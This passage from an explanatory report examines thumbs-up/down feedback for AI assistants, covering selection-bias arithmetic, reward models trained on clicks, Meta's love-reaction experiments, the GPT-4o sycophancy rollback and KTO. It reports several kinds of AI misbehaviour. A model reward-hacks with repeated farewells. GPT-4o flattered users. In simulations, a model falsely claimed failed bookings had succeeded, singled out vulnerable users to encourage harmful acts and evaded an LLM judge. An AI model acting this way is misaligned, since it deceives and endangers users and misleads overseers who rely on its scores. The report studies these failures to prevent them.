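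Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had compared a regenerated response with the original, and 29% had written a comment. They recruited through social media, AI forums and a paid survey site, where they screened people partly on whether they had given feedback, so these figures should not be read as click rates.

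More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Daily users were somewhat more likely to have used the thumbs buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak, and most kinds of feedback were spread fairly evenly across demographic groups. The sample does not represent ChatGPT's users then or now, but these associations give the clinic a reason to check whether its clicks come mainly from patients who are comfortable with the technology.

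Seventy-eight respondents had given no feedback through ChatGPT's interface. Their main reasons were:

| Reason | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Did not know about the option | 27 |
| Lacked time or interest | 21 |
| Were satisfied and saw no need | 17 |
| Did not know how | 7 |
| Were dissatisfied but thought feedback would not help | 1 |
| Other | 5 |

Of the 78 people who explained why they gave no feedback, 17 said they were satisfied and only one had given up on being heard. This fits the idea that satisfied users click less, although the numbers are small and most of the 78 gave reasons unrelated to satisfaction.

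Cooper and Zafiroglu also found that the interface encouraged quick, frequent ratings from individuals, mostly about how well the system performed. Among people who wrote comments, raising a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives. The interface did not let users discuss a response with one another or change a rating later. Only 11% of commenters had received any follow-up.

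If the clinic copied this design, a patient's thumbs-up on Monday would still count even if the patient learned on Thursday that the advice was wrong. People who never use the assistant cannot rate it, so patients who find it confusing and telephone instead would have no effect on its score.

### How unequal click rates change the score

Suppose that a share *q* of responses satisfies the patients who receive them. Satisfied patients click at a rate *a* and always press thumbs-up, while dissatisfied patients click at a rate *b* and always press thumbs-down. Out of *N* responses, *Nqa* receive a thumbs-up and *N*(1 − *q*)*b* receive a thumbs-down. The observed share of thumbs-up, *p*, is therefore

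$$p = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel and *p* equals *q*. Otherwise the score is wrong by an amount that depends on their ratio. This is easier to see if both shares are written as odds, the number of successes per failure:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

If dissatisfied patients click five times as often as satisfied ones, the observed odds are one-fifth of the true odds.

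*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives the example of a deployed system with a score of 34% and an estimated true quality of 83%. To produce that gap, dissatisfied users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to click as satisfied ones, which is the ratio of the true odds (0.83/0.17, or about 4.9) to the observed odds (0.34/0.66, or about 0.52).

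The skew can also make the worse of two versions score higher. Suppose each version of the clinic's assistant gives 1,000 responses, and satisfied patients click thumbs-up 1% of the time. Version B fails less often than version A, but its failures are more infuriating, so a larger share of the patients who encounter them click thumbs-down.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied patients | 800 | 900 |
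| Thumbs-up, at 1% | 8 | 9 |
| Dissatisfied patients | 200 | 100 |
| Click rate when dissatisfied | 5% | 12% |
| Thumbs-down | 10 | 12 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 44% | 43% |

Version B satisfies 90% of patients and version A 80%, yet A has the slightly higher score. Assigning patients to versions at random would not solve this, because the difference in clicking comes from how the versions fail, not from who uses them. With only about 20 clicks each, random variation would be much larger than a one-point gap, but the same rates would produce the same wrong order with 20,000 clicks each.

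### The source of the 34% and 83%

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, take these two figures from an earlier publication that Morandi co-wrote with Gupta, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025). It is a defensive publication, which describes an invention publicly to make it harder for anyone else to patent. The abstract describes a system for correcting biased feedback but doesn't identify a product or include any measurements.

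The 83% is weaker evidence than the 34%. Morandi and Viswanathan call it a "recovered" quality, meaning an estimate made after correcting for bias. They do not report any check of it against ratings of a random sample of the responses. If the correction was too strong, the true figure could be much lower. The example shows how large the skew could be, but it does not establish that any real product had a 49-point gap. BlenderBot 3's gap of about 35 points is based on published counts and independent ratings, though much of it came from disagreement about quality.

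### Correcting for who clicked

Morandi and Viswanathan propose using software to group users' requests by topic, based on similar meaning, and count the requests, clicks and thumbs-up in each group. The software then averages the groups' scores, weighting each by its number of requests rather than its number of clicks.

Suppose the clinic's assistant answers 8,000 questions about appointments and 2,000 about prescriptions. It satisfies 90% of patients on the first topic and 50% on the second. Patients rate 1% of the responses about appointments, giving 72 thumbs-up out of 80 clicks, and 10% of those about prescriptions, giving 100 out of 200. Pooling all the clicks gives 172 thumbs-up out of 280, or 61%. Weighting each topic's score by its share of questions gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, which is the actual satisfaction rate.

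This works only if satisfied and dissatisfied patients click equally often within each topic. If they do not, each topic has the same problem as the whole. The clinic can observe how many responses receive a thumbs-up, *qa*, and how many receive a thumbs-down, (1 − *q*)*b*, but it has three unknowns. For example, if 1% of the responses on a topic receive a thumbs-up and 2% a thumbs-down, either of these explanations would fit:

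| | Satisfied patients | Their click rate | Dissatisfied patients' click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre assistant | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| Good assistant | 80% | 1.25% | 10% |

No number of clicks can distinguish between the two. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore build prior assumptions about how people click into their statistical model. They assume that satisfied users click about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with wide margins around both figures. They make no specific assumption about quality.

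The result still depends heavily on the assumed ratio. In the clinic's example, a ratio of 2.5 turns the observed odds of 1 to 2 into true odds of 1.25 to 1, or 56% satisfied. Within one standard deviation, the model's ratio runs from about 1.4 to 4.6, which would put satisfaction anywhere from 41% to 70%.

#### Results on simulated clicks

Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on a public collection of responses that GPT-4 had scored. They counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as good, which made 62.5% of the responses good, and then simulated users who clicked at different rates on different topics. In each test they set a limit on how much more often dissatisfied users could click than satisfied ones. The table gives the error in percentage points:

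| Highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied click rates | Plain average | Weighting by topic | Weighting plus prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The full method was off by 4 to 13 points. The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the range in the detailed results starts at 2.5, so the 25 is probably a misprint. When the highest ratio was 10, the four versions of the model without the prior knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points. When satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked equally often, the full method did worse than no correction because it assumed a bias that was not there.

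The simulation also favored the method. The model's assumed click rate of 7% matched the average the researchers had programmed into their simulated satisfied users. Simulated users never pressed the wrong button, and at the ratio of 10 they rated 16.7% of responses, about 28 times the rate at Google. The researchers left out the 49% of responses that their software could not assign to a topic.

A company using the method would have to set the assumed click rates for its own product. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest deriving them from the observed counts by guessing that about half of all responses are satisfactory. Putting the resulting rates back into the formula gives 50% satisfied whatever the counts were, so the assumptions pull the estimate towards the original guess. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the wide margins absorb the error if true quality is between 30% and 70%, but the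 83% in their opening example is outside that range.

Even in the simulation, the corrected estimate was imprecise. At the ratio of 10, it was 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions with new random click rates, so it was not too narrow. But a clinic could get a similarly narrow interval by asking about 30 randomly chosen patients whether they were satisfied, provided they all answered.

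### When the score is too high

The score is too high if satisfied users click more often than dissatisfied ones, and too low if they click less often. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, of which 79.8% received a thumbs-up. If 70% of all Claude's users were satisfied, satisfied users must have clicked about 1.7 times as often as dissatisfied ones. If 95% were satisfied, dissatisfied users must have clicked about 4.8 times as often. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which figure is closer, even though the sample is large enough to keep the margin of sampling error to about 0.1 percentage points.

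A score can be too high because unhappy users leave. In the study of Google's coding assistant, developers whose messages had been more negative were slightly less likely to return in the following weeks (a correlation of 0.15). Users who leave no longer give thumbs-down, so a product's score could rise as its least satisfied users stop using it.

When a product asks for a rating also affects the score. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examines 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through practical tasks. Users who never started a task gave the assistant an average of 3.05 out of 5, those who started one gave 3.84, and those who finished gave 4.17. A product that requested ratings only at the end of a task would get them mostly from the last group.

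Most of the 5,000 ratings were positive, and they clustered at 1 and 5. The paper infers that people mainly leave ratings after very good or very bad experiences. That is plausible, but the ratings can't show how people who didn't respond felt. Three outside annotators rated 100 of the conversations, 20 at each user rating from 1 to 5, and gave an average of 2.7 against the users' 3.0. BlenderBot 3's crowdworkers, by contrast, were more generous than users. The clinic therefore can't correct its score by assuming that outsiders always rate lower, or always rate higher, than patients.

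### When a trend is still useful

A biased score can still show whether a product is getting better, as long as the ratio of *b* to *a* stays the same. If that ratio is 5 and satisfaction rises from 80% to 90%, the thumbs-up share rises from 44% to 64%, about twice the real improvement.

The score can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the responses. The clinic might move the buttons, add a menu after thumbs-down or start serving a new group of patients. Recording thumbs-up and thumbs-down separately, each as a share of all responses, makes some of these changes easier to spot. Version A received a thumbs-up on 0.8% of responses and a thumbs-down on 1%. If a new layout halved how often satisfied patients clicked, thumbs-up would fall to 0.4% and the score would drop from 44% to 29%. Thumbs-down would stay at 1%, which would give the clinic a reason to check the layout before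 the model.

The mix of topics can also change. *Who's in Charge?* uses rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 to track how often the model's replies risked distorting people's beliefs, values or decisions. The share of such replies rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Users had begun to discuss riskier subjects, but the share also rose within those subjects, so the change in topics could not explain the whole trend.

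They could not rule out a change in who left ratings. As models improve, fewer people have simple failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the rated sample. Suppose 100 of the clinic's rated conversations include 50 simple failures and five with seriously worrying advice. If the developers fix 40 of the simple failures and those patients stop leaving ratings, 60 rated conversations remain. The share with worrying advice rises from 5% to 8%, although there are still five of them. Before acting on such a trend, the clinic could have its doctor read a random sample of conversations from each period, including unrated ones.

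## What happens when ratings steer training and launches

If the clinic uses clicks only to measure its assistant, a biased score misleads the staff without changing the responses. But if a developer trains a language model to get more thumbs-up clicks, or launches whichever version gets the most, the responses shift towards whatever made people click, which may be a kind tone or a welcome but wrong answer.

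### From clicks to rewards

A language model writes new responses throughout its training, and no user has rated them. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict the click. It takes in a conversation and a response, and estimates the probability *p* that a user would press thumbs-up. Its error on each past response is

$$L = -\left[s\ln p + (1-s)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

where *s* is 1 if the user pressed thumbs-up and 0 if not. For a response that did receive a thumbs-up, an estimate of 20% gives an error of 1.61 and an estimate of 80% gives 0.22. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average error as small as possible.

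Reward models usually learn from pairs, in which a person has chosen the better of two responses to the same prompt. Clicks come from separate conversations, so it is harder to tell whether a thumbs-up was due to the response, the question or something earlier. To test how much this matters, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, deleted one response at random from each pair in a public dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. This model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better response than one trained on full pairs. However, the labels came from people who had compared two responses, so they were probably more reliable than users' clicks.

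When the reward model's scores steer the language model's training, small preferences can grow quickly. Suppose 1% of responses end with a goodbye and the reward model always scores those highest. A batch of four responses to one prompt has a 3.9% chance of including at least one goodbye. If the language model perfectly copied the top-scoring response in each batch, the share of goodbyes would be 3.9% after one round, 15% after two and 47% after three. Real training is less extreme because developers add other rewards and penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

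A new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one keeps its weight. Suppose the clinic gives each response a helpfulness score *h* from 0 to 1 and adds the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, *u*, multiplied by a weight *w*:

$$R = h + wu$$

One response asks the child's age before giving advice (*h* = 0.8, *u* = 0.2). Another reassures the parent straight away (*h* = 0.6, *u* = 0.9). If *u* has a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.82 and 0.69, so training favours the question. Raising the weight to 0.3 changes the totals to 0.86 and 0.87, so training favours the reassurance.

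### Meta's love reactions

Han and colleagues used this approach on the Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a response to give it a heart, called a love reaction. Only about 0.1% of responses receive one, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had a heart.

They chose love reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. People whose share of love reactions was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. For thumbs-up the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down 7% lower. These are associations, and someone who already liked the chatbot might both leave love reactions and come back.

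The reward model predicted love reactions well. On conversations not used to train it, it scored a loved response above an unloved one about 85% of the time. The researchers also had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. Across the versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions when real users tried them. None of those versions had been trained directly to earn love reactions, though, so the result shows only that the score works for ordinary updates. A model trained to raise the score might do so in ways that those versions did not.

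Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied only the weight on the love reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
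| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals for the two increases run from about 1% to 19% and from 19% to 37%. They would be wider if the calculation accounted for people who sent many prompts.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for a reward model trained on pairs, the deficits of 0.07 and 0.25 mean that the baseline's response would win about 52% of helpfulness comparisons against the moderate version and 56% against the aggressive one. The paper's introduction describes the increase in hearts as coming "while maintaining helpfulness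 and safety", which is too generous to the aggressive version.

The researchers read the responses and found a more cheerful tone and more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?"

The farewells are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure. Users often left a heart as they finished a conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to write farewells like "Bye! Sending Love!" whether or not the user was leaving. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version responded with farewells turn after turn. The moderate version used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline,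 but the researchers did not see it repeat farewells like this.

The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also tended to give low scores to correct refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to offset those low scores. They recommend using the love score to approve new versions only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

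### Four biases in thumbs data

Another Meta team was more reluctant to train directly on clicks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase how many people used the characters and how much they chatted. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared responses, and the team also built models to predict thumbs-up and other user behaviour.

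The thumbs-up predictor largely agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made it easy to exploit:

| Bias | What happened in the data | What training could encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Users often ignored an early clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer | Long answers instead of questions |
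| Endings | Users often clicked at the end, when flattery and good wishes were common | Flattery and farewells |
| Uneven ratios | The balance of positive and negative labels differed between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation | Scores that depend on the task, not the response |
| Earlier turns | Signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation affected the prediction | Scores that depend on the user's mood, not the latest response |

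The delay would be a serious problem for the clinic. If the assistant asks a child's age, the parent may not click until the next response gives the advice. Training on those clicks would discourage the assistant from asking, even though failing to ask was one of the most common faults the doctor found.

Because of the last two biases, a reward model can predict clicks accurately and still be little help in choosing between two responses to the same prompt. It might only detect conversations in which people tend to click. That could account for some of the 85% accuracy in the love-reaction study, which compared responses from different conversations.

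Nie and colleagues therefore kept the click predictors out of direct reinforcement learning, where a model repeatedly adjusts its responses to earn a higher reward. Instead, they had candidate models write several responses to each prompt and selected the best ones for fine-tuning. Predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation served as extra scores in that selection. This still favours responses that attract clicks, but it gives the model less opportunity to learn new ways to exploit the predictors.

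#### The version 12 setback

The team's caution also followed a disappointing result. Version 12, from November 2024, increased the number of people using the characters by only 0.05%, which could be chance, and reduced how much they used them by 2.9%. Before the live test, one reward model had scored the new version's responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on real users' prompts, but in only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted the reward model, exploiting patterns that did not hold more widely.

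This is weak evidence against thumbs data in particular, because the 70.7% came from a model of annotators' preferences, not a predictor of clicks. Nie and colleagues cite the version 12 failure as one reason for keeping user signals out of direct reinforcement learning, but they do not say those signals caused it.

They also recommend keeping a reward model's win rate below 65%, and write that versions 13 to 15 did so. But their detailed results show that version 14 reached 68.1% on users' prompts, and it was one of the most successful versions, with gains of 8.8% and 11.2% on the two engagement measures. Its win rate on internal prompts was 57.3%. A large gap between the two win rates may therefore be a better warning than a high win rate alone, though one failed version is not enough to establish either rule.

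An unwanted habit may have a cause other than the reward. In another experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the language model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case in which user ratings influenced both training and a launch. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its answers aimed to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea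 had potential. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

Among other changes, the update altered memory, used fresher data and added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the new version stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

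The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these favourable numbers against its expert testers' sense that the model "felt" slightly off. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before the launch. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem more precisely than OpenAI's account suggests.

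The A/B tests could not provide an independent check because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which training had also used as a reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the tests. Flattery could improve the tests' other measures too. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that researchers are so used to improving measurable scores that they find it hard to act on a gut feeling.

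OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Users soon complained about the flattery, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

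### How far the thumbs were to blame

OpenAI attributes only part of the problem to thumbs data. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, so it "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI also says that memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. It reports no comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed.

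OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, says the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the company uses thumbs data when shaping its models' behaviour. Lambert infers from the later account that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs and that this reward was too easy to exploit. That fits OpenAI's description, but the company has not given enough detail to confirm it.

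Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more direct explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. If the thumbs reward first appeared in April, it cannot have caused the March version's sycophancy.

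Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between two responses. According to extracts on the website of ziyunli, ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day. Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. The effect on use was much larger. In a passage that Low (2025) reposted, one person who had worked on the model called it a "wow" bump. These choices differ from a thumbs-up, but they also measure what pleases a user at the time.

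Sycophancy can arise without any clicks from a product's users. *One Bias After Another*, published in March 2026, tested five reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. The suggestion made a reward model favour the wrong answer when it would otherwise have favoured the right one between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. An attempt to remove the bias from the models' internal calculations helped in many cases but made one model worse on mathematics problems. A company that dropped its thumbs reward would still need to test for sycophancy.

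### Whether the changes held

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. The post does not explain what changed. It says the company cares more about whether people achieve what they came for than about time spent or clicks, though it still pays attention to whether they return.

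GPT-5, released that month, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but not at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and circulated a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

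OpenAI did not abandon user ratings. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in December 2025. According to the story that Low reposted, he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the earlier approach and could now benefit from it. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) nevertheless describes a revolt among them, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

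More recent evidence is limited. In September 2026, some users said ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, but a reviewer's five tests in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* suggested otherwise. The following month, the Hungarian article *Egy korszak véget ér* in PCWPlus reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they were wrong.

OpenAI has therefore worked on sycophancy while continuing to value the signals that may have contributed to it. None of these reports describes a launch that OpenAI stopped because testers disliked a model with good A/B results, so it is hard to know whether the company has kept its most important promise of May 2025.

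### Training on simulated users

Flattery annoyed enough people for OpenAI to notice it within days. Harm that affects only a few users could be much harder to detect. Several months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings could produce such harm. The experiments used small models that are now old, mainly Llama 3 8B, and other language models played the users and rated the responses.

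In one test, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. The clinic's doctor had found the same fault when the assistant confirmed an appointment that was not in the diary. A patient who believed the confirmation might well have pressed thumbs-up.

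In another test, simulated users talked to the model as they would to a therapist. Some rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence, while others preferred responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first, vulnerable group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else suitable advice. The average rating would look excellent because both groups were satisfied. Someone reading 30 random conversations would more likely than not see none from the vulnerable group.

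Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same on sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety examples, which made up to 75% of the training data in some experiments, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores.

Williams and colleagues also used an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which reduced harm in several tests. In the booking test, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behavior was harder for the judge to detect.

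The simulated users were designed to reward harmful behaviour, so these experiments cannot show how often real people do. The model also had information about each user's personality, which made targeting easier, though Williams and colleagues report similar results when it was not told who was gullible. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. The Meta and OpenAI cases have since shown milder problems with real users, but not that a deployed model learned to single out vulnerable people.

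### Limiting the damage

Developers still have good reasons to use ratings despite these problems. Annotators follow a company's instructions and may not want what its users want. Han and colleagues found that the love score predicted how users would react to ordinary updates, and that giving it a small weight raised the number of hearts with little loss of helpfulness. The worst effects appeared when they tripled the weight. Developers can therefore try several weights and stop before the other scores fall too far, as Han and colleagues did.

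They also suggest counting the love reward only when a response is helpful enough. In the earlier clinic example, a minimum helpfulness score of 0.7 would exclude the premature reassurance, however likely it was to get a thumbs-up. Training could still favour the kinder of the responses that passed. The clinic would need a helpfulness score that penalised missing questions and warnings, or an unsafe response could pass.

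Nie and colleagues rely even less on clicks. Six of the eight versions they released publicly improved both engagement measures, so a team can make progress without using click predictors as direct rewards. But those versions also benefited from other changes, such as image generation, and more engagement does not necessarily mean people were better off.

However much weight training gives to clicks, a launch test needs some evidence that training did not reward, such as the doctor's blind comparison of the old and new versions. In Meta's live test, the heart count showed only that the aggressive version was more popular. The researchers found that it kept saying goodbye when they read its responses.

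## What buttons are good for and what other feedback adds

A clinic that keeps clicks out of training and launch decisions can still learn from them. Pressing a button takes a patient about a second. The clicks come from real patients, including some with questions the developers would never have thought to test. They also arrive on the day something goes wrong, while the doctor may not read that day's traces until the following week.

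### A reading queue

The simplest use of a thumbs-down is to decide what to read next. The clinic's software can queue every conversation that received one. The doctor reads each conversation from the beginning, because the error may have come several turns before the click. She writes notes as she would for any other batch.

Judging by the crowdworkers' ratings of BlenderBot 3, someone reading such a queue of disliked messages would have found bad ones about 1.7 to 3.5 times as often as someone reading messages without clicks, depending on the reason given.

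The queue still contains only a small part of what went wrong. Of the clinic's 40 thumbs-down in a month, 26 were for faulty advice. Suppose the assistant gave 10,000 responses that month, and the doctor also read 100 of the other 9,960 at random and found faults in eight. That suggests about 800 more faulty responses outside the queue, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 350 to 1,500. Faults were about eight times as common in the queue as in the random sample, but the queue held only about 3% of the estimated total.

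She needs the random sample to estimate the failure rate and to find faults that patients don't notice. If she has time, she can also read some responses that got a thumbs-up, since a few may contain bad advice that pleased the patient.

### Noticing a sudden fall in quality

Forty thumbs-down a month is roughly ten a week. If patients click independently of one another, there will be 15 or more by chance in about one week in 12, and 25 or more in less than one week in 20,000. If the count jumps to 25 just after the developers update the search software, they have good reason to read the new thumbs-down conversations immediately and consider undoing the update.

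They should divide the number of thumbs-down by the number of responses, because the count can rise in a busy week even if the responses are no worse. They should also count patients instead of clicks, because one angry patient can press the button ten times. A clinic with a tenth of the traffic would expect one thumbs-down a week and could learn little from a week with three.

This alarm works only for faults that patients notice, so it could miss an update that removed the advice about when to seek emergency care.

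### Training on unpaired labels

Some teams will still want to train on clicks. DPO (direct preference optimisation), a common way to train a model on people's preferences, needs two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one someone preferred. Clicks seldom come in such pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, that learns from single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable.

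During training, the software compares the model with a frozen copy from before training. For each labelled response it calculates *r*, the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the model has become to write that response. The reference point *z*₀ is the average of *r* over the responses the model now tends to write, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall. Training then tries to increase a value *v*:

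$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{for a desirable response} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{for an undesirable one} \end{cases}$$

The function *σ* turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, *β* controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two *λ*s are weights. If both weights are 1, *β* is 0.1 and *z*₀ is 0, raising *r* from 0 to 10 raises the value of a desirable response from 0.5 to 0.73 and lowers the value of an undesirable one from 0.5 to 0.27.

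The weights can compensate for uneven numbers of labels. With ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues would give each desirable example 10 to 15 times the weight of an undesirable one. In the original KTO experiments, it usually worked best to give the desirable examples at least as much total weight as the undesirable ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), however, says that in KTO a thumbs-down should have the stronger effect, because people feel losses more than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving undesirable examples more total weight may be better for tasks such as preventing toxic responses, and medical advice is probably closer to those.

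KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for one trained with DPO. A model trained with KTO on only one response from each pair still solved 50.0%. *Bathys* (2026) also reports that KTO worked better than DPO for training an AI search agent.

Ethayarajh and colleagues took these labels from datasets in which someone had compared two responses, not from clicks by a product's users. They labelled the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable, an assumption they call naive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data directly. The format fits, but the results don't show how well KTO works when users choose when to click and may not recognise a mistake.

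KTO gives little weight to examples that are very hard for the model to fit. This may limit the effect of accidental clicks, but it can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples. This weighting is unlikely to help with a consistent bias, such as rewarding flattery, because a consistent pattern is easy to learn. When labels conflict, KTO favours the majority by default, which is a poor way to decide whether a response needs a safety warning.

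Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran the nearest test with real users in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They took conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat, and had a language model identify praise and complaints in users' next messages. They then used KTO to train two small models on the responses that had drawn this feedback. The results were mixed. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, Mistral 7B improved from 3.09 to 3.88 with one collection and 5.08 with the other, while Vicuna 7B hardly changed. On the harder WildBench, Vicuna fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the collection.

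### Menus, comments and marked passages

With a menu of reasons, like the one a practitioner described to van der Maden and colleagues, the user makes one more click and the team learns roughly what kind of fault to look for. A patient whose complaint is not listed may choose the nearest option, which makes the listed complaint look more common than it is.

A written comment can describe a fault that nobody expected. Writing one takes more effort than clicking a button, and far fewer people in the 2023 survey of ChatGPT users had written a comment than had used the thumbs. Many comments are too vague to act on. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes "The flow is not natural" and "wrong" from real conversations. A comment can also be specific but mistaken about the cause. For example, a patient may complain that the assistant ignored the question when the search software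 had fetched the wrong leaflet.

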